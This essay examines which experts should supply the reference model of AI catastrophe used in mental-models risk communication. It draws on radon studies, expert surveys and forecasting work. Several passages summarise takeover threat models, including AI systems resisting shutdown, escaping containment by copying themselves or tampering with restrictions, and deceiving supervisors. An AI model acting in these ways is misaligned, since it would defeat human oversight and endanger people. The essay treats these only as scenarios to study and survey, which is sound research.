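# Which experts should define the reference model of AI catastrophe in risk communication

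## What an expert model is and why its source matters

Risk communication is the exchange of information to help people make good decisions about a possible harm, such as radon in a basement or a flood. People who write such messages need to know what their audience already believes, and one way to assess those beliefs is to compare them with an expert model. An expert model is a diagram of the causes, events and actions that bear on a risk. Researchers draw it from specialist knowledge and score lay beliefs against it. A belief that contradicts the diagram counts as a misconception.

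Researchers can apply the same method to AI catastrophe, the possibility that AI systems kill a large part of humanity or worse. To do so, they need an expert model of an event that has never occurred, and the specialists who could supply one disagree. Someone has to choose the model's source, meaning the people or writings it draws on.

### The mental models approach, step by step

A lay mental model is what a non-specialist believes about how a risk arises and what anyone can do about it. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the mental models approach to risk communication at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Their do-it-yourself manual, *Risk Communication* (2002), explains the approach and draws on their work on radon, nuclear energy sources in space, electromagnetic fields, climate change and sexually transmitted diseases.

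The work begins with the expert model, usually in the form of an influence diagram. Decision analysts devised these diagrams to summarise uncertain situations. Boxes stand for events or decisions, and an arrow from one box to another means that knowing the first should change one's prediction of the second. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, give the example of an arrow from a person's age to severe COVID-19. Leaving out an arrow means that one factor has no direct bearing on the other. In a simple diagram for radon, arrows would run from gas seeping out of the soil to its concentration indoors, then to the dose that reaches the lungs, and then to lung cancer. Arrows would also run from smoking to lung cancer and from a decision to reduce radon to the indoor concentration.

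No single specialist needs to know all of this. Morgan and colleagues, in the chapter *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, describe drawing the diagram as a creative act that forces experts to reflect on the structure of their own field. They also want the diagram to include only what bears on the audience's decisions, since a radon specialist knows far more than a homeowner needs. But experts help define those decisions, because they know which remedies exist. They therefore influence the model through their judgments of both what is true and what is relevant.

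Interviews with lay people come next. *Mental Models Interviews*, a chapter by the same authors, says the diagram must be nearly complete before anyone designs the interviews, because it guides their topics. The interviewer still tries to impose as few outside ideas and terms as possible. Bostrom (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*, reports that the radon interviews opened with "Tell me what you know about radon and any risks it poses." Only later did interviewers ask about exposure, health effects, ways of reducing the risk and the interviewee's own home.

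Starting with an open question matters because a specific question can teach people the answer. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) describes interviews in which people spoke warmly of smart electricity meters and expected them to give advice on each appliance. If the interviewers had begun by explaining what the meters do, they would have corrected this mistaken belief before hearing it.

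Researchers then code the transcripts by matching what each person said to the expert model. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend two independent coders and regard 70% agreement as relatively good for a complex scheme. If an interviewee raises a topic that the diagram lacks, the coders can add a code for it. Specialists also read the transcripts and mark possible misunderstandings.

Ten to fifteen interviews often capture the most common beliefs, but estimating how common each belief is requires giving a questionnaire to a larger sample. The radon questionnaire listed statements, some correct and some reflecting mistakes people had made, and asked respondents to mark each one as true, maybe true, don't know, maybe false, or false. The expert model determines which answers are scored as correct.

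The last step is to write a message and test it, for instance by asking readers to think aloud as they go through a draft. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a scoping review with searches from February 2014, found that only 12 of more than 100 studies had done both. All 12 reported a benefit on at least one measure, but only five reported assigning participants at random. The reviewers also point to a bias that is hard to avoid, because the same researchers usually write both the message and the questions that measure its success. Readers of the message may do better partly because the questions cover what it contains.

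### The coding categories in the radon case

The group's first mental models study was about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Bostrom's account of the results sorts lay knowledge by whether it is accurate and whether it bears on a decision the person faces. The table gives one statement of each kind.

| Category | Definition | Radon statement | Task for the message |
|---|---|---|---|
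| Correct | True, and specific enough to guide a decision | Radon causes lung cancer. | Reinforce it |
| Missing | A concept in the expert model that the interviewee leaves out | A homeowner can reduce the radon level in a house. | Supply it |
| Wrong | An erroneous belief, which contradicts the expert model | Surfaces stay contaminated with radon unless someone cleans or renovates them. | Correct it |
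| Peripheral | Not central to the decisions the person faces, even if true | Lead is one of the decay products of radon. | Put it into perspective |

The belief that radon causes lasting contamination shows why the distinctions matter. Radon decays within days, so the problem largely goes away once a homeowner keeps the gas out. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recall that interviewees instead pictured something like the toxic material at a hazardous waste site. People who think this way may see little point in testing a house that seems beyond repair. In over 30% of the people studied, Bostrom found a link between leaving out radioactive decay and believing in lasting contamination. A message that explains decay can therefore fill the gap in their knowledge and correct the false belief.

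The most harmful omissions were common. Half of the interviewees named no way to reduce radon, even when asked directly. Other results depended on how strictly the coders read a statement. In the interviews, 63% said that radon causes cancer, 21% that it causes lung cancer and 29% that it causes breast cancer. Bostrom treats a very general statement as a defect in itself, because people need knowledge specific enough to tell one risk from another. A coder who accepts "causes cancer" will count three times as many interviewees as correct as one who requires "causes lung cancer". So even for a well-understood hazard, the level of detail in the expert model affects how ignorant the public appears.

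### How the method finds its experts

Researchers usually build an expert model by reviewing the scientific literature and convening an expert panel. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom cover these steps only briefly because scientists already know how to do both. Some teams interview specialists, and others reuse an existing model. For example, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes a study of beliefs about ionising radiation among about 15 members of the public in each of four countries: France, Romania, Slovenia and Poland. The researchers compared these beliefs with expert models from an earlier study, which had interviewed around 30 nuclear experts.

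Kara Morgan and Fischhoff advise correcting the expert model by adding factors that lay people raise and, where necessary, recruiting scientists with the missing expertise. In a Kenyan study of a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses, the experts had not known that consumers refused the treated meat because they feared the chemicals. But these corrections mostly add concerns the experts had overlooked to the diagram, and seldom overturn what the experts believe about the physical process.

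Specialists disagree about ordinary hazards. In *Risk Perceptions* (1997), Bostrom, one of the method's founders, cites a finding by the political scientists Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith that life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than scientists in other fields did. University scientists also tended to see greater risk in them than scientists who worked as business consultants did. Experts disagree partly because one may take "risk" to mean the worst possible outcome and another the average expected loss.

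These disagreements rarely undermine an expert model because they concern the size of an effect, not its mechanism. Two radon specialists may differ on how many deaths low household levels cause and still draw the same boxes and arrows. A different panel would still count the belief that radon causes lung cancer as correct and the belief that it causes breast cancer as an error. The scoping review states the assumption behind this practice, which is that the expert model will be technically more accurate than the public's. Decades of measurement support that assumption for radon, so a researcher can recruit whichever competent specialists are available.

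### Why AI catastrophe is a harder case

Bostrom's 1997 article describes two ways to estimate a probability. An analyst can extrapolate from known frequencies, such as using last year's road deaths to estimate the danger of driving over a holiday weekend, or can state a degree of confidence and revise it as information arrives. Only the second way is available for AI catastrophe, because no AI system has caused one. An expert's estimate may be well informed, but there are no past cases to show whether it is better than another expert's.

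Specialists also dispute how likely the event is, and groups of them stayed far apart in a 2022 forecasting tournament. They disagree about the mechanism too. Some expect that an AI system could pursue goals its developers never intended and resist attempts to stop it. Others worry more about people using AI to make weapons, and still others doubt that either would end in mass death. Experts on a radon panel argue about how strongly one factor affects another, whereas experts on AI catastrophe would disagree about which factors belong in the model.

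Once researchers have fixed an expert model, coders score answers that contradict it as errors. The belief that people would simply switch off a dangerous system may therefore count as sound under one source's model and as a misconception under another's. Bostrom wrote in 1994 that disagreement among experts makes it fairly meaningless to call lay perceptions of risk irrational. She was discussing definitions of risk, but her point applies more strongly when the mechanism is in doubt. The meaning of "don't know", the midpoint of the questionnaire scale, also depends on whether experts agree. It shows a gap in knowledge when the question is whether radon is a gas, but it may be the most accurate answer available when the question divides specialists.

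For some hazards, researchers can also check their work against something other than the expert model. The scoping review describes a video that taught young women about sexually transmitted disease. Women who watched it did no better on the knowledge questions than those who received a book or a brochure, but in clinical tests six months later, women in the comparison groups were twice as likely to have a diagnosis. Researchers have no comparable test for beliefs about AI catastrophe. If the source of the expert model is mistaken, a message based on that model will still raise scores on the researchers' own test.

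The audience's decisions also give less guidance. Bostrom separates choices about one's own exposure, such as a homeowner buying a test kit, from choices people make as citizens. Each person has considerable control over the first kind but little over the second. Nearly all decisions about AI catastrophe are civic, such as whether to support a law or a slower pace of development. Specialists disagree about which of these measures would help, so the choice of source also affects which actions appear in the diagram.

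### Four sources and three outcomes

Four groups are the obvious candidates. Machine-learning researchers build or study AI systems, and surveys usually find them through their conference papers. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Policy specialists study how governments and institutions handle AI, or advise them on it. The groups overlap, since many alignment researchers also publish at machine-learning conferences.

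Whoever supplies the model must also choose its final outcome, because studies of AI risk cover at least three. In the forecasting studies that matter most here, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which is more than 800 million deaths in a world of about eight billion. Extinction is the death of all or nearly all humans, though the exact threshold varies by study. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and some studies also include a permanent loss of human control over the future.

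These outcomes overlap but don't form a simple scale. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people in a year would be a catastrophe, though the survivors might rebuild. Some studies would count a world in which AI systems held power permanently as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone stayed alive. The difference affects the coding. Suppose an interviewee says that AI could do terrible damage but that plenty of people would survive. This statement is consistent with a model that ends in catastrophe, but it contradicts the final arrow in a model that traces a path to extinction, so a coder using the second model may mark it wrong.

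## What the model must contain and who knows each part

Morgan and colleagues want the audience's decisions to guide what goes into the diagram. This was simple for radon, because most homeowners face the same decisions about whether to test the house and whether to pay for repairs. Communication about AI catastrophe has several audiences with different decisions to make, so whoever commissions the model has to pick an audience before looking for experts.

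A voter choosing between candidates needs to know whether a measure the candidates propose, such as compulsory safety testing before a company releases an AI system, would make a catastrophe less likely. The boxes that matter to the voter come early in the chain: how fast systems gain abilities, what pushes companies to release them, and which laws could change either. An official who plans for emergencies can do little about any of these, but must decide which services need backups, who may order a network disconnected, and how much warning to expect. The official's diagram therefore needs boxes for warning signs, the speed at which harm spreads, and services that would fail together.

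A box that appears in both diagrams may still need different detail in each. A hospital that has lost power needs generators whether the cause was an AI system pursuing its own goals or a criminal using one. The official needs to know which it was only later, when deciding whether an arrest would end the attack, but the voter needs to know from the start, because a law against criminal use doesn't address how companies train their systems. The same lay belief can therefore be central in one model and peripheral in another. For example, it is important for the voter to know that companies are racing each other, but this is little help to an official deciding how many generators to buy.

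### Four kinds of content

An expert model can contain causal structure, probabilities, countermeasures and value judgements. Causal structure is the set of boxes and arrows, and probabilities are the numbers attached to them. Countermeasures are actions that the audience, or someone it can influence, might take. Value judgements concern what counts as a catastrophe and how much risk is acceptable. Published models often mix these components, although the way a lay belief can be wrong differs between them.

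Some beliefs about causal structure are plainly false. Someone who thinks an AI system cannot affect anything outside a computer is wrong, because companies already let such systems send messages and place orders. No one can show whether other structural beliefs are true, such as the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become kind. A coder who marks that idea wrong is reporting one side of a dispute.

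Similarly, anyone can check some beliefs about countermeasures, such as whether a government has the legal power to withdraw an AI product from sale. Whether using that power would prevent a catastrophe is a causal prediction, and a coder can score beliefs about it only as confidently as the source's knowledge of the mechanism allows.

Probabilities are harder to score. If a member of the public puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 30% and an expert puts it at 1%, nothing anyone has observed contradicts either of them. Even extinction would refute only a person who had given it no chance. But a coder can detect a contradiction within one person's answers without an expert's help. For example, someone might give a 50% chance that AI will kill a million people by 2050, and a 20% chance of extinction by 2100 if that happens. Together these imply at least a 10% chance of extinction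 by 2100. If the same person then estimates that chance at 2%, at least one answer has to change.

Specialist knowledge cannot show that a value judgement is false. Some people think a permanent loss of human control would be a catastrophe even if nobody died, and others disagree. Specialists hold such views too, and their choice of the model's final box can reflect them. Researchers can include questions about these views in a questionnaire, but they shouldn't score the answers as right or wrong.

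### A diagram with six boxes

The table presents a small model for a general audience, with scale of harm as its outcome, and compares what the four candidate sources know about each part.

| Box | Arrows lead to | Who has relevant knowledge | Who lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gains | Deployment; failure of oversight | Machine-learning researchers, from building and testing systems; superforecasters, on published trends over a few years | Most policy specialists |
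| Misaligned goals or misuse | Failure of oversight; scale of harm | Alignment researchers on goals; policy specialists with a security background on misuse | Superforecasters; machine-learning researchers who have studied neither |
| Deployment | Failure of oversight; scale of harm | Machine-learning researchers inside companies; policy specialists on law and competition | Alignment researchers with no experience of releasing products |
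| Failure of oversight | Institutional response; scale of harm | Alignment researchers on monitoring and shutdown; policy specialists on inspection and incentives | Superforecasters |
| Institutional response | Scale of harm | Policy specialists | Machine-learning and alignment researchers |
| Scale of harm | (outcome) | Superforecasters, on death tolls in past wars and pandemics | Machine-learning and alignment researchers |

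No source covers every row. Coverage of the last row is weakest because the people who know most about mass death belong to none of the four groups. Epidemiologists know how a disease spreads, and grid engineers know how long a city can go without power. A panel of AI specialists would leave this row to people without expertise in it, even though it bears directly on whether an interviewee is right that plenty of people would survive.

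Superforecasters are practised at estimating the probability of events that someone else has described, more than at working out what would cause those events. Few have special knowledge of how an AI system acquires its goals.

The second box combines two mechanisms. It would match both an interviewee who fears that criminals will use AI to make a weapon and one who fears that an AI system will turn on its makers. These two interviewees would probably support different laws, so a model for voters should split the box in two.

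Small diagrams also leave out steps that a coder needs to judge an argument. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) makes this point about formal models, using the example of a rocket aimed at the Moon. A model with a stationary Moon can't help evaluate the argument that the rocket will miss because the Moon will have moved, however accurate the model is otherwise. The paper then lists what a model would need to evaluate one argument for extinction. Among other things, the model would have to let the AI system modify or dismantle almost any part of its surroundings, and allow for at least one way round the restrictions on the system, such as acting through people, copying itself or tampering with the restrictions.

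The same problem arises with the belief that people could simply unplug a dangerous system. The six-box diagram has an arrow from failure of oversight to scale of harm, but no box for a system that has copied itself to other machines. A coder could tell which arrow the belief concerns, but couldn't use the diagram to judge whether the belief is right.

### Judging rival experts

The researcher who recruits the experts is usually a novice in their fields. Goldman (2001) examines this situation in *Experts* and defines an expert in the strong sense as someone with many true beliefs in a domain and the skill to answer new questions in it. This definition helps little in choosing between people who disagree about AI catastrophe, because applying it requires knowing who is right. In Goldman's weaker sense, an expert thoroughly knows the existing evidence and what prominent researchers think of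 it. All four groups contain people who meet this weaker standard. They can explain why specialists include an arrow in the model, but can't settle whether it belongs there.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, one of which is the quality of the experts' arguments. A novice usually can't check the premises but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this test delicate because a practised debater can look better informed than a real authority.

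The novice can also count how many experts take each side. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this works. Let H be a disputed claim, such as that an advanced AI system would resist being switched off, and let X and Y be two experts who endorse it. The weight of their joint endorsement is

P(X endorses H | H true) / P(X endorses H | H false) × P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H true) / P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H false).

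Suppose X has an 80% chance of endorsing H if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The first ratio is 2, and a novice who began at 50% should move to 67%. If Y is equally reliable and reached the view independently, the second ratio is also 2 and the novice should move to 80%. But if Y just repeats whatever X says, the second ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at 67%. The same holds whenever Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true. A hundred alignment researchers persuaded by the same book may therefore add little to the evidence its author provides, and the same goes for machine-learning researchers who share a laboratory's scepticism.

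Credentials, another of Goldman's five sources of evidence, have the same weakness, since they show that established members of a field agree the candidate understands its methods. A doctorate in machine learning shows an ability to build and study systems, but no doctorate certifies that its holder can predict how a society would respond to an attack.

Goldman also recommends looking at experts' interests. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI researchers have interests on both sides. Some machine-learning researchers hold shares in the companies whose products they assess, while many alignment researchers depend on funders who already take the danger seriously. Goldman warns that a whole research community may overstate its evidence to win money, and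 an outsider will find that hard to detect.

He considers track records perhaps the best evidence available to a novice. Only a specialist can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. An expert who keeps passing such checks has earned some trust. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be checked this way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check them, and if it doesn't, that outcome will be consistent with forecasts of both 1% and 30%.

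The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise that interviewers can easily confuse. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise can discuss it fluently with practitioners but can't do it themselves. Collins, for example, gained interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics through years of fieldwork among physicists. A superforecaster who has argued with alignment researchers for months may describe their case accurately, and so may a policy specialist. The person drawing the diagram needs the same fluency in every field that feeds into it. But nobody has contributory expertise in AI catastrophe as a whole, only in parts of the problem, such as training a model or running an emergency service.

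### Experience without feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took opposite views of expert intuition for much of their careers, Kahneman documenting its errors and Klein its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that experience produces skilled intuition only where the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and people can learn those cues through practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care work under both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection in a baby before the blood test does. Long-term political forecasters do not work under these conditions, and the article cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting political events far ahead.

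They also describe "fractionated expertise", meaning that a professional is skilled at some tasks in a job and unskilled at others. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. The confidence of such professionals is a poor guide to their accuracy, because feedback on the tasks they do well can make them overconfident about the rest.

All four sources fit this description. A machine-learning researcher learns within days or weeks whether a new training method works. Alignment researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether their monitoring finds it. Superforecasters get scores on questions that close within a year or so. Policy specialists see whether a bill passes, though they may wait years to learn what it did. None of them has received feedback on a judgment about AI catastrophe, and the most experienced among them may be the most tempted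 to trust their intuition about it.

By these standards, nobody qualifies as an expert on the event as a whole. The best reply is that an event without precedent can have parts with precedents, and experts can know both the parts and how they connect. Safety engineers can work out which combinations of failed pumps and valves could cause a meltdown at a nuclear power station without a record of past meltdowns. Kahneman and Klein were also writing about intuition, whereas people who don't share an author's instincts can check an explicit argument step by step.

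The reply supports some parts of an expert model better than others. Engineers have failure rates for pumps, but nobody has a reliable rate for how often AI systems deceive their supervisors. Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence, but Kovarik and colleagues observe that even indirect tests of extinction risk typically require building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. Experts also get no feedback on whether they have connected the parts correctly or left out a path. An expert can therefore have good grounds for one link in the model and still have little basis for the probability of catastrophe.

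### Structure from published literature

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, also defend using established methods for a novel danger. They accept that losing control to a machine would be new, but argue that the danger, like other technological catastrophes, consists of events and conditions linking people with the technologies they develop. They took their model's structure from published writing, mainly by authors concerned about superintelligence, meaning an AI system significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

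The model combines an influence diagram with a fault tree, which shows an undesired outcome at the top and its possible causes below. An AND gate means that every cause beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Barrett and Baum place six necessary conditions under their top event. It must be possible for an AI system to reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself, and someone must build a system that can begin the process. Attempts to contain it must fail. People must fail to give it safe goals, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and it must not be deterred from using its power.

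Each condition has a familiar objection that people give as a reason not to worry. Someone who says engineers would keep the system locked away denies the third condition, and someone who says a superior mind would be benevolent denies the fifth. Barrett and Baum cite scholars on both sides of the benevolence question and assign no probability to either view. A coder using their tree can therefore record that an interviewee has identified a point the outcome depends on, but can't mark the interviewee wrong about it.

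Countermeasures appear as decision boxes with arrows to the events each might affect. Review boards for risky research, for example, could influence whether anyone builds the self-improving system. Voters might have some say over review boards and research funding, but little over confinement measures that engineers design into the software.

Barrett and Baum drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" where their reading left the logic unclear. One such gate joins safety measures that developers build in before self-improvement starts with those they take during it. If either set would be enough to prevent disaster, disaster requires both to fail, and the gate is AND. If safety needs both sets, one failure is enough for disaster, and the gate is OR. If each set had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure would be 25% with AND and 75% with OR. The label shows that the specialists'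 causal structure is itself uncertain, which an ordinary arrow would not show.

The model also contains an explicit value judgement. Barrett and Baum decline to define a major global catastrophe, except to assume that the existence of a superintelligence able to dominate humanity would not be catastrophic in itself. They call this position contestable and say they are not advocating it. A study that counted permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe would need a different top event.

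A model built from literature is easy to inspect because a critic can trace each branch to a publication. But the choice of publications shapes the model, just as the choice of panel shapes one built from expert judgment. Barrett and Baum deliberately limited their model to self-improving systems that seize control, so it has no separate path for a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen. Their sources also predate today's large language models, and one of their main routes to superintelligence is the digital emulation of a whole human brain.

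### Structure from interviews

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, obtained a structure by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Each interview lasted about an hour and began with the participant's estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers defined extinction as a fall in the world population below 5,000.

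The interviewer then asked participants for events, usually at three successive dates, that they thought at least 10% likely and that would substantially change this estimate. For each event they discussed, participants estimated the chance of extinction if it happened. These estimates form a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how a forecast would change after an event. Institute staff turned the suggested events into 75 questions precise enough to be settled later.

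McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer to each would be expected to shift a person's forecast of extinction. A question about an event that would double the forecast but has almost no chance of happening scores low. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts completed the main ratings, but only four to six experts answered each question. The experts put the chance of extinction at 16.8% on average and the superforecasters at 0.25%.

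Among the events that could occur by 2030, both groups gave the top rank to AI systems depriving many people of access to such things as their money, the vote or the internet. The superforecasters judged that this would multiply the risk by 13.4, and the experts by 1.9. Applied to the group averages, these factors would raise the superforecasters' estimate to about 3% and the experts' to about 32%. The two groups agreed that the event belonged in the tree but disagreed about the probabilities before and after it.

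On another question, the two groups disagreed even about the direction of the effect. If it became feasible to make pathogens capable of causing extinction, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI would rise by a factor of 1.9, while the experts' would fall to 0.8 of its previous value. With so few experts, that fall may be noise. Still, a lay belief that such pathogens would add to the danger from AI could match one group's arrow and contradict the other's.

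These trees need further work before they can serve as expert models, because McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links to be causal. For example, one highly ranked question concerned revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most current AI systems. High revenue might signal growing danger because it reflects rapid progress, but cutting revenue would not necessarily make anyone safer. An emergency planner could still use the trees as a list of warning signs, but a voter would need to know which policies change the outcome, and the institute treats forecasts about policies as a later stage of research.

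McCaslin and colleagues found their experts through their funders and their own networks, then asked participants to recommend others. They wanted a range of views, but 13 of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10%, so the researchers added the superforecasters partly to represent lower estimates. They therefore can't tell whether the two groups differ because of their training or because the study selected them for their opinions. Recruiting through networks also makes it less likely that the experts reached their views independently, and under Goldman's calculation agreement is extra evidence only if they did.

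Part of the study tested whether outsiders can stand in for experts. Before the main survey, five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well chose the questions they thought those experts would find most informative. The experts did not rate these questions above the others. A question the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half of the early rankings, about AI systems making purchases on their own, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. The numbers are small, but the results are a reason to be cautious about letting a well-informed acquaintance describe what a group of specialists believes.

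## Machine-learning researchers and alignment researchers as sources

People who want an expert estimate of the danger from AI usually ask machine-learning researchers or alignment researchers, the two groups with technical knowledge of AI systems. The typical machine-learning researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5%. Polls of people who work on AI safety have produced medians between 20% and 30%. But the polls used different questions and recruited people differently, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with what either group knows.

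### How AI Impacts surveys machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known surveys of machine-learning researchers. It ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. A journal version with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) adds details of the 2022 survey.

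For the 2023 survey, the team looked for everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered each $50, or an equal donation to charity, for taking part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of those invited, 2,778 (15%) responded. This method misses engineers who don't publish, including some who know most about how companies test and release their products.

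Many of the questions concern the pace of progress, but some relate to boxes in an expert model. Grace and colleagues asked how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of 11 traits. Of the researchers who answered, 82% thought such systems were likely or very likely to find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent rated only one trait below an even chance, taking actions to attain power, and a prominent argument for extinction depends on that step. The median respondent also gave about even odds to the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. This argument is closely related to the self-improvement condition in Barrett and Baum's fault tree.

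More of these researchers worried about misuse. 73% said that one listed scenario, AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. A model drawn from these answers would include a path through misuse and show doubt about machines that seek power. But AI Impacts asked about each event separately, and respondents mostly did not say how one would lead to another, so whoever drew the diagram would have to supply many of the arrows between events.

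### Four wordings and their answers

AI Impacts asked respondents about an extreme outcome in two ways. One was a question about the long run, in which respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad effect.

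The other question asked directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Since this outcome includes a permanent loss of control, the answers are estimates of existential catastrophe, not just extinction. The question had three versions in 2023, and AI Impacts randomly assigned one to each respondent.

| Question | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Median and mean, 2022 |
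|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effects are extremely bad, for example human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 5% and 14% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 5% and 15.7% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 10% and 20.5% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | Not asked |

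Some of these answers contradict each other. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the group that AI Impacts asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as the group it asked about AI advances in general. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the means differ by about 2.7 standard errors and the 2022 wave showed the same pattern. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. A communicator who used the number from the narrower question would give one path to extinction a higher probability than researchers gave all paths combined.

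The long-run question produced the lowest mean, although it assumes very capable AI and covers a wider range of bad outcomes. Respondents had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which may have led them to assign less to catastrophe. Forecast dates are also sensitive to wording. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but did not give them a 50% chance of being able to take over all occupations until 2116. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain the gap.

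Machine-learning researchers disagree widely even when they answer the same question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A study could accurately report either figure as the view of machine-learning researchers.

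Kauk also put this question to 241 large language models. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When asked for the most likely cause, they answered loss of control 88% of the time. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, since the models were probably trained on published surveys, and cautions that AI systems may convey a consensus that people don't share.

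Journalists have also simplified the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls headlines from early January 2024 announcing that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey cannot support that wording because, as AI Impacts concedes in an *FAQ* answering criticisms of its methods, nobody knows how much of the 5% respondents meant for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

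The median probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer. The 5% estimate may therefore reflect a general outlook more than a calculation that researchers update as the technology changes. Anyone building a model now should still consult the 2024 wave first, because AI systems have changed a great deal since the autumn of 2023.

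### The 85% who did not reply

Critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts answers that 95% of the people who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5% on the direct questions.

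Some groups replied less often, but their underrepresentation affects the results in different directions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, though they make up only around a tenth of the population surveyed. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the danger.

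These checks make it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the 5% figure. They do less to protect it from a moderate number of missing sceptics. On the long-run question, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Suppose that a share s of the non-respondents would all have answered below 5%, and that the others would have answered as the respondents did. Because non-respondents make up 85% of the population, the overall share answering 5% or more is

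0.578 × (1 − 0.85s).

The median drops below 5% if more than about 16% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. AI Impacts reports a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% might have done so, and thinks even that is unlikely. At 10%, the median would stay at 5%, but only narrowly. The survey therefore supports "a few per cent" better than exactly 5%. A median of 0.1% is much harder to believe, because most of the people who ignored the invitation would have to disagree sharply with those who accepted it.

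The journal version compares its results with a 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences, which also points to a few per cent. In that survey, 524 of 2,652 people took part, and their median probability for an extremely bad long-run outcome was 2%. The journal version also cites a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, in which 36% of the 327 respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That outcome is closer to the death of a tenth of humanity than to extinction, and the answers cannot be converted into a probability because respondents were asked only whether it was plausible.

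### Surveys of alignment researchers

Alignment researchers have spent more time on how the steps toward catastrophe connect. *Big Picture AI Safety* is a set of interviews with AI safety researchers from 2023 and early 2024. The interviewer asked them to describe a world that had avoided catastrophe and explain what people had done to prevent it. The interviewer also asked which research was most likely to reduce the risk, how it would do so and whether it could backfire. A model-builder could use the answers to draw countermeasure boxes and the arrows leading from them, which the AI Impacts data mostly lack.

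In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer also asked participants to rely on their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others. This was an attempt to obtain the independent judgments that Goldman says make agreement informative, but the request cannot undo the influence of years spent reading the same authors.

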